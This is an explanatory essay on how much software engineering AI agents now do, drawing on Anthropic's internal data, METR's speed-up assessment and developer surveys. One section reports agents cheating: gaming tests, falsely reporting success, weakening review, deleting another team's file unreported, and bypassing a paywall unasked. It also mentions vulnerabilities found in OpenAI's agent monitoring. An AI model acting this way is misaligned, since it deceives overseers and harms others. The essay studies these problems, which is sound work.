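The web browser and C compiler that Cotra described in March are still among the clearest examples of agents building something large. Both had clear specifications, which removed much of the need for supervision. C, for example, has a published standard and many existing programs that can be used to test a new compiler. An agent can compile one of these programs, run it, and compare the result with that of an established compiler, without asking anyone what the new compiler should do. People still chose the projects and what the programs had to match.

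Anthropic reports a newer result that is even easier for a computer to check. Fable 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting a long, famously difficult proof as code whose every step a computer can verify. This is strong evidence that a model can keep a very large technical project coherent. But the project had no customers, and nobody disagreed about the goal, because mathematicians stated the theorem centuries ago and proved it in the 1990s.

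Anthropic also writes that the model helped its engineers complete software migrations that would have been infeasible without it. In a migration, engineers move an existing system to a new language or platform, so the new system can be judged against the old one. By Anthropic's description, engineers were still involved.

For ordinary commercial software, the evidence is mostly testimonials. Franzen cites Joe Haddad, an engineer at the web company Vercel, whose team had spent weeks working on projects with other models. With Fable 5.2, the team finished them and got them approved in a few days. Anthropic selected this account for its launch, and someone still had to approve the projects. Franzen suggests that companies measure how long each change takes to pass review and how often a person has to redirect the agent. No detailed public record of this kind seems to exist for a large commercial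 product that agents built and then kept running by themselves.

### Cheating and false reports of success

An engineer who works unsupervised also has to report honestly on what she has done. If she tells her manager that the refund system is fixed when she has only switched off the failing test, she hasn't completed the task, and the manager is worse off than if she had said she couldn't fix it. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI agent similarly cheats to pass a check without doing what the check was for.

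Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

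| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, gives the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models that cheated least were all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. This helps the Davos forecast, which the best models could fulfil even if the average one did not. But the models rank differently on cheating than on quality of work, since Fable 5.2 cheats about five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra.

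If a company's agents completed 500 tasks a week and cheated as often as they do in Gray Swan's scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about four tasks, Fable 5.2 on about 20 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 314. Four in 500 may be better than some human teams manage, but all 500 would be reported as successes, and nobody would know which four weren't. An engineer who checked one task in ten at random would catch one cheat in ten on average.

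Cheating rates in real work could be higher or lower than Gray Swan's, because they depend on how often an agent gets the opportunity to cheat. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to search the records of 8,600 sessions of real work with coding agents for two kinds of misconduct. These were overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task complete, and weakening the review of the agent's work without the user's permission. Severe cases were either blatant or had serious consequences.

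Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions and severe evasion of review in 1.9%. In sessions from Transluce, the AI research nonprofit that did the study, the rates were 0.1% and zero. One agent that had to convert a set of tests failed to convert one, deleted it, and then announced with a check mark that it had converted the tests. The study came out in August, so it doesn't cover the latest models, and the two sets of sessions differ too much to support a single rate for the industry. The study does show that the problem occurs outside laboratories.

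Agents may cheat more when they work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. Of those that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

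These rates are far above Gray Swan's, probably in part because Vaid's instructions emphasized passing the tests. Even so, the experiments weaken the case for replacing human reviewers with a second agent that checks the first one's code. Agents that share a record of their work can pick up the same bad habit, so more cheats could get past both and reach customers than if the two failed independently. Companies could reduce this risk by hiding rejected work from the other agents.

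Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a further worry that minor cheating is a warning about how a model will behave when more is at stake. InternetUA mentions some support for this from Anthropic, which found in August that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

A company could still let GPT-6.2 Astra update an internal web page unsupervised, since somebody will notice a mistake and can easily reverse it. But in the code that pays out refunds, one false report of success could cost the company more than paying an engineer to review the model's work for a year.

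## How Anthropic and OpenAI build software with their own models

By late 2026, Claude was doing most of the coding at Anthropic and much of the testing, reviewing and debugging. People chose the goals, directed the agents and checked much of their work. The Davos forecast should come true first at companies like Anthropic, which can use their best models before anyone else. The evidence from Anthropic shows how people and models divide the work, but not the exact share that models do. Most of it dates from March to August, before Anthropic released its current models.

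Many of the figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the paper that gave Claude's share of merged code. Its authors work at the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company.

### What models and people do at each step

People still choose the goals. Anthropic describes how an engineer's assignments change with experience. A beginner is asked to fix a broken export button, a more experienced engineer finds out why the network slows under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can do the beginner's job and often the experienced engineer's, but Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. Planning the next quarter is partly management, so these gaps count only partly against the forecast. But engineers also make smaller choices of this kind every day, such as which of five bugs to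 fix first.

Anthropic tested Claude on one such choice, the next step in an investigation. Its staff found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had chosen badly and taken a detour. They showed models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly half the time, Claude would improve on about 42% of their decisions, and on fewer if they usually chose well.

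Once someone has set a goal, Claude can often design the solution. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best that they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

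Anthropic's broadest evidence about design is the success rate of Claude Code sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judges these sessions too, and counts one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. Its judgments could be too generous, since Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output to better work by people. An engineer may also miss a mistake and so not correct it, and a bug that appears a week later won't show up in the session.

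The mix of tasks can also distort the trend. The success rate will rise without any improvement in the model if engineers stop giving Claude the problems it handles badly, and it will understate the improvement if they give Claude harder problems each month. Even if the 76% figure is accurate, about one open-ended session in four failed or needed correction.

People now type little of the code themselves. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Many of its staff thought that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though not everyone agreed. Their opinion is useful evidence because they have to build on this code. But they knew which code was Claude's when they judged it,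 and engineers who have stopped writing code by hand have less and less recent human work to compare with Claude's.

Models do best where a computer can score every attempt. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that real training will become 52 times faster.

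Agents also write tests. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of Anthropic's October study of its workforce, lists this among their common tasks, along with checking code, maintaining infrastructure and migrating codebases. A model that misinterprets a request may repeat the mistake in both the code and the tests. For example, if the finance team considers a refund late after five days but the model uses ten in both, every test will pass even though the code is wrong.

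A Claude reviewer checks each proposed change to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. This is a useful result because those bugs had got past some very good engineers, but it doesn't show how many false alarms engineers would have had to read. Claude may also be worse at finding mistakes in code that it wrote itself. People at Anthropic still review code, and they have become a bottleneck because Claude writes it faster than they can read it.

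It is less clear to what extent agents release software on their own. Anthropic writes that Claude "shipped" more than 800 fixes in April 2026, but an engineer oversaw the work.

Those fixes are also the company's most striking example of repair. They cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in its API, the service that other companies' software uses to access Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, which comes to about a day and a quarter per fix. The estimate is one person's guess about work nobody did by hand, and Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude.

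Such projects can badly distort a measure based on hours. If a team of 20 engineers did all its usual work by hand that month while Claude did the 800 fixes, the engineers would have put in 20 months of work and Claude the equivalent of 48. Claude would then have done 71% of the total without taking over any of the team's usual work. A fair test of the forecast should therefore leave out most of the work that people would never have done.

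Claude also fixes urgent problems. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a short description of the incident. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Anthropic chose the example, but the job was real and open-ended, and the engineer did little beyond pointing out the problem.

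### Engineers as managers of agents

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees direct were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, according to Wilmers and colleagues, not counting agents that run entirely on their own. The agents' share of the work could be more or less than six sevenths, because in an hour an agent can do a person's whole day of work or nothing useful.

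The agents could do more if people answered them faster. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) highlights the finding that an agent spends 80% of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person to answer. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The waiting may be harmless, since an idle agent costs much less than an idle engineer. But it shows that in a typical session, the agent still does some work and then needs something from a person.

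Anthropic employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than twice the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's analysis of chat summaries and covers the whole company, so the share for engineers could be quite different.

Employees can't read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues found that doing so would take half the working week even for those in non-technical jobs. People have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing, which the study calls "meta-work". Because some output goes unread, it is harder to tell whether models work end to end. If engineers rarely correct the output, the work may be good, or they may be missing mistakes in the parts they don't read.

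### More code than speed

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that coding models were giving a total speed-up of 15–20%. His engineers were already merging several times as much code as in 2024. A month later, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced on the same kinds of projects without AI. The median answer was about four times as much.

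Polls like this are weak evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that also relied on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

In July, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out the speed-up from the amount of code instead, in a note that some colleagues disagree with. Kwa's simplest model treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else:

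output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI, and Kwa takes it to be half. If other work stays the same and code increases eightfold, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This answer hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers will have moved most of their time away from coding. To produce eight times as much code in the time left, they would need AI to have made them about 23 times faster at it, which would free a lot of time for other work. Kwa calculates a total gain of 2.75 times in this case. If code is a good substitute, researchers will be coding nearly all day, and AI need only have made them about four times faster at it. Kwa's total gain is then 3.07 times.

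The model's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 experiment with open-source developers, the central estimate was that changes made with AI were 1.83 times as long. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which implies a gain of about 2.1 times. People may also write barely useful code, or write more code because they enjoy working with AI. On the other hand, the model assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 times and thinks a gain of less than two is unlikely.

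A company speeds up less than its researchers do, because they also need computing power for their experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. With the amount of computing held fixed, it gives these results:

| Researchers' speed-up | Pace of research | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3–1.4 times | 1.15–1.2 times | Amodei's estimate, if he meant the pace of research |
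| 2.5 times | 1.7 times | Kwa's estimate |
| 3.5 times | 2 times | What a doubling would require |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | The staff poll |

So Amodei's 15–20% and an eightfold rise in code are less contradictory than they look. Timing also explains some of the difference, since code per person more than tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had just under doubled the speed of its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, says Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with less conviction, because models were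 doing too well on its best tests for the results to be informative.

The version Anthropic showed METR was less certain than the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and two is far smaller than the uncertainty, but a doubling due to AI is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

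### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR published a much fuller assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives its main findings. The evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and together worked about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the evaluators didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

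By one estimate, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprising if the rate were nearer 1.3 or three times the earlier one.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for that lower figure. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the recent improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

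METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. That is compatible with what Anthropic said in August, although the earlier rate isn't quite the rate without AI, because engineers were already using some AI then.

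Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up its competitors, which is a plausible reason. The evidence might not settle the question anyway, since METR found that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

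METR disclosed that it took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable.

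The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, because Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5, and because unreleased models make the acceleration easier to see.

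### Why a doubling doesn't settle the forecast

A doubling in the speed of research would be some evidence that models are doing most of the engineering. According to Kwa's note, it would require researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast, which "basically requires coding to be >90% automated".

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers a much larger effect on researchers. She didn't work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

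1. A model's abilities depend on training compute and on better methods. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so to double the overall pace, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers' speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times.
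3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the speed-up has to be larger still, perhaps ten times.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. But the same doubling implies a speed-up of 3.5 times under Kwa's assumptions and ten times under hers, so estimates of how much AI helps researchers depend heavily on the assumptions used. Cotra also relies on METR's judgment that AI caused most of the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgment.

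Even a precise figure for the pace of research wouldn't show who does the engineering. Suppose it takes ten days to test an idea: four to write and debug the code, two to decide what to try and interpret the result, and four waiting for the computers. If a model takes over all of the engineering and finishes it in half a day, the test takes 6.5 days, and research goes only about 1.5 times as fast. If a model instead wrote no code but suggested such good experiments that researchers needed half as many, the pace would double while engineers still did all of the engineering.

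METR also measured scores on well-specified tasks, and it is uncertain how closely those scores track broader real-world abilities. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". This is evidence against models doing all of the work at Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence about whether they do most of it, because the most important parts of model training are a small and unusually difficult portion of what software engineers do.

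### OpenAI and Google

METR described its access to Anthropic's data as unprecedented, and outsiders know less about how engineers work at OpenAI and Google. The available evidence suggests a similar division of labor. At least one OpenAI researcher had stopped writing code by hand by January 2026. But if Naam's low estimate of the length of tasks that models can finish there is roughly right, staff still have to split longer jobs into pieces or check the results closely.

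OpenAI also runs agents inside the company under an automated monitoring system. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system and found vulnerabilities in the version OpenAI used up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production systems, but METR hasn't verified this. Engineers who supervise such agents have to watch for unwanted actions as well as bugs. During an internal statistics project at Anthropic, for example, Claude got around a paywall to obtain vote counts from Georgia without anyone asking it to.

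In April 2026, Google engineers were still approving AI-generated code. This would meet the loose test's standard for end-to-end work, which allows people to review and correct the work. Whether it meets the middle test depends on how often engineers send the code back, and the share of code written by AI doesn't measure that.

### Whom Anthropic still hires

Anthropic still hires engineers. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that the company has tripled in size and hires more technical staff than before. Since early 2025, the share of junior people has fallen from 27% to 9% among its technical hires and from 21% to 14% among its technical staff.

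These percentages don't necessarily mean Anthropic has fewer juniors. If its technical departments tripled along with the rest of the company, 14% of the staff now would be twice as many people as 21% was before. If it now makes three times as many technical hires, 9% of them is the same number as 27% was before. But advertisements for junior positions have fallen sharply since December 2025, so the number of juniors may now be shrinking too.

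In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. 腾讯科技 reports that performance engineers, who make programs run faster, felt the change especially strongly, and one person said it almost overnight changed what the team needed. That fits Anthropic's speed test, in which Claude went from slightly worse than a skilled person to far better within a year. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise and implementation.

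A growing company could still hire experienced engineers even if models do most of what engineers did in January. An engineer who can direct several agents may be worth more to Anthropic than before. But the company would have little reason to pay for so many experienced engineers if models could already do practically all of the work given only a goal.

### The companies' interest in the answer

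Anthropic sells the tools whose benefits it is measuring. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported in early November that the company planned to list its shares that month, in what could be the largest such offering ever. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the motives behind the workforce study for this reason. A company about to sell shares has an interest in showing that its product can multiply what each employee produces.

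Anthropic also has reasons to play down the speed-up. A doubling of progress due to AI would cross the threshold in its safety policy and could strengthen the case for regulating it. Cotra notes that Anthropic told investors in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and based on METR's report, she thinks it already has. In August, Anthropic publicly estimated the speed-up at less than twofold, which was a cautious reading of an uncertain number. Amodei was more generous when he said "absolutely true" about the share of code. So we can't assume that every figure from Anthropic is too high.

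Amodei answers this suspicion by saying that commercial pressure keeps Anthropic honest with itself. He told Patel that the company has no time for tools that only make people feel productive, and that it sees the real results every few months when it launches a model. Patel replied that if coding models helped so much, the company with the best one should pull ahead, yet the leading companies kept trading places. Amodei said the advantage had been too small to matter until recently but was growing, and that some competitors were using Anthropic's models too.

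## How other companies use AI in software work

By mid-2026, professional developers reported that coding agents were writing a little under half of their code, and people still decided what reached customers. The Davos forecast therefore looks much weaker for the whole software industry than for Anthropic. It could still pass the middle test, which only one leading AI company has to meet. But the strict test requires models to do practically all of the work everywhere, and the 2026 surveys show nothing close to that.

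### Companies that pushed AI, and one that pulled back

Few companies outside the AI labs say publicly which steps they have handed to agents, who approves the results and what has changed. Many measure how much their staff use AI, but Amazon's experience shows why that is a poor guide.

In late October 2026, Kobie (2026), in *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated that neither the developer role*, reported that Amazon had told its software engineers that not every task needs AI. Amazon's use of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI providers count to measure and bill usage, was surging, and the company wanted staff to stop "tokenmaxxing", or running up their AI use for its own sake.

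Amazon built an internal leaderboard called Kirorank to track how much AI employees used, according to the anonymous blog vibecodehq.pages.dev, which relays a Financial Times report. Some employees ran agents excessively to climb the leaderboard, which raised costs without producing more work, and Amazon shut it down. A company that used token counts to measure agents' share of the work during this period would have seen that share appear to grow.

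Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year, according to the same blog, which cites Gizmodo. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast that the spending hadn't led to a measurable increase in completed projects or developer productivity. This account is third-hand and concerns models that are now out of date. Productivity gains can also be too small or too scattered to show up in a company's figures.

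*One Developer Is All You Need*, published in May 2026, describes a more encouraging case at an established company with a lot of existing software. A single developer used AI agents to fill the role of a squad, the small team that would normally share such work. This is closer to what Amodei had in mind, because the agents replaced the developer's teammates instead of just helping the developer write code faster. But one person still directed the agents, and we can't tell from one success how an average developer would do. According to the paper, few studies have looked at teams of agents under a single human.

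The Debian project, whose volunteers maintain a free operating system that many companies run on their servers, rejected an outright ban on code from language models and left disclosure voluntary (Smith, 2026, *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban*). Whoever submits a change has to review it, test it and answer for it. An agent may therefore do everything up to submission, as long as a person vouches for the result. That is compatible with the middle test if the person rarely has to correct anything.

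Banks would be a harder test than any of these companies because they face stricter rules about who may change their systems. Detailed public accounts of how banks use agents seem even scarcer.

### What developers hand over

Surveys cover far more workplaces, but in less depth. Between May and July 2026, JetBrains, which sells programming tools, asked more than 15,000 professional developers what percentage of the previous month's code had been written by agents. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports averages of about 47% written entirely by agents, 38% written by the developer with some AI help, and 27% written by hand.

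These add up to 112% because people chose from ranges such as 21–40% and JetBrains used the midpoints. Scaling them to 100% gives roughly 42%, 34% and 24%. The averages also hide large differences between developers, whom JetBrains sorted into three groups:

| Group | Share of developers | Code entirely by agents | Code with some AI help | Code by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coders | 31% | 84% | 15% | 6% |
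| AI-assisted coders | 47% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Manual coders | 23% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

About 22% of all developers let agents write more than 80% of their code. Senior developers do so more often than juniors, perhaps because it takes experience to give an agent good instructions and notice its mistakes. JetBrains calls these people "coders" because the question was about producing code, not the rest of the job.

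For the rest of the job, the best recent source is *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It has 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that, of those who develop with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well, 61% to debug, and only 20% to deploy software, operate it or fix problems in running systems. If these developers ran the online shop, they would usually have an agent write the refund fix, then release it and watch for errors themselves.

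Many developers also handle communication without AI. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a consultancy's summary, reports that 46% don't use AI for communication and don't plan to, while 58% use it to write or improve tests and about half use it to understand an unfamiliar codebase. An engineer's communication includes tasks such as asking the finance team what "late" means.

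Whole tasks are harder to count than lines of code, and neither survey gives the share that agents complete from start to finish. The nearest evidence is how many people use agents. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) compares a smaller survey from April 2026 with the previous year's main one. Daily use of agents at work had risen from 14% to 37%, and was 40% among developers and 52% among software architects, who design systems. As the title suggests, people were still supervising most of these agents.

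### How much developers trust the output

Trust in AI has grown too, but most of it depends on being able to check the output. Of the 14,304 people who answered Stack Overflow's 2026 question about trust, 48% said they trusted AI's output when they could easily verify it. Another 16% trusted it only for low-risk work, and 12% didn't trust it for most tasks. Just 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

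Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI, up from 31% a year earlier. That comparison is misleading, because the 87% includes people who trust only what they can verify. About 23% trusted AI with many tasks, including those who did not trust it with important decisions.

The sample also has weaknesses. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and mostly hear about the survey through Stack Overflow. Many developers now visit the site less because they ask AI their simple questions instead, so the survey may miss some of the heaviest AI users.

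A survey by DORA, Google's research program on how organizations deliver software, provides a baseline from before Davos. It ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025 and covered developers and others in the industry. According to Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), more than 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 24% trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal", while 30% trusted it little or not at all. A member of the DORA team adds in *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) that AI increased the amount of software organizations delivered, often at the expense of stability.

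DORA's explanation is that AI amplifies whatever an organization already does. Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) describes small, local productivity gains that disappear in "downstream chaos". For instance, if the shop's tests are unreliable, an agent that writes refund code twice as fast will also give the team twice as many confusing test failures to investigate. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) says that DORA's May 2026 report repeats this point and describes productivity dipping during the first one to three months of adoption, before output climbs.

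### Where the time goes

A survey by Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking work, found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI. InfoQ reported these figures in *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

Models improved a great deal over that year, so they probably did not become less helpful. Developers may have got used to working with AI and lost their sense of how long things took without it. The respondents may also have differed between the two years, or the time people save on writing may now go into other work that AI creates. Atlassian has some evidence for this last explanation, since engineering leaders reported spending even more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI's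 output.

A survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, gives similar evidence. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that agents had sped up writing code and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo makes money from these problems, but Atlassian has no such reason to report that AI is saving less time.

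### How reviewers fall behind

Code review is the clearest example of a step that slows down when another speeds up. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe for *The AI Code Review Report 2026*. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that half said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests than before AI. Forty-five percent said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

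A small increase in the number of changes can cause a large delay. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle five changes a day, and its engineers open four. Changes arrive at irregular times, and some take longer to review than others, so a queue forms now and then even though the reviewers have time to spare. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from opening a change to the end of its review is:

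average time = 1 / (c − a) days

Here c is the number of changes the reviewers can handle in a day, and a is the number that arrive.

| Changes opened per day | Average time to get through review |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 day |
| 4.5 | 2 days |
| 4.75 | 4 days |
| 5 or more | No stable average, because the queue keeps growing |

An increase of 25% takes this team from four changes a day to five, the most its reviewers can handle. At six a day, about 20 changes pile up over a month of 20 working days, and the next one waits roughly four days for review. Agents that write code ten times faster would therefore increase the team's output by only 25%.

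Pull requests are also getting bigger. If each one takes 25% longer to review, reviewers who could handle five a day can handle only four, and they would fall behind even if engineers opened no more pull requests than before.

The team could have its engineers spend more of their day reviewing, which is part of what happened at Anthropic. The reviewers could also read less carefully. Some of this is probably happening already, since only 26% of LeadDev's respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as those written by people. An approval from someone who doesn't understand the change is recorded as human review but provides little of its protection.

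Or the team could let an agent do some of the reviewing. If engineers and their agents open eight changes a day and an AI reviewer approves half, people review only four, and the average time returns to one day while the team releases twice as much as before. This works only if the AI reviewer's approvals are safe. Of LeadDev's respondents, 47% said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written, though people may read some of it too. Only 14% said their organizations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

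Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, thinks the problem starts earlier. When engineers' time was expensive, product managers decided which ideas were worth building before anyone wrote code. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, Gill told Kerner, "review is the only gate left". On this view, some changes in the queue should never have been requested, and faster reviewing would only help them reach customers. Gill has an interest in selling reviews, but the unnecessary work by Amazon's agents suggests that the problem is real.

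### Outages and their causes

Hasty review may lead to failures. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organizations have had outages as a result of AI code. Survey answers are weak evidence of a cause, because many large changes now include some AI-written code. A manager can truthfully say that an outage involved AI code even when a person's mistake caused it. An incident report that identifies the faulty change, who or what wrote it, and why the checks missed it would be much stronger evidence.

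People can easily draw the wrong conclusion from the prominent outages of November 2026. On Friday 13 November, the US aviation regulator grounded all departures for more than four hours, while Microsoft's Outlook and Teams were failing for businesses around the world. In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, software writer Woodruff (2026) uses these and other failures that week as a warning about unreviewed AI code. But Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage, and Woodruff believes it. Woodruff argues that if such failures happen under careful human engineering, they will get worse when people stop reading the code.

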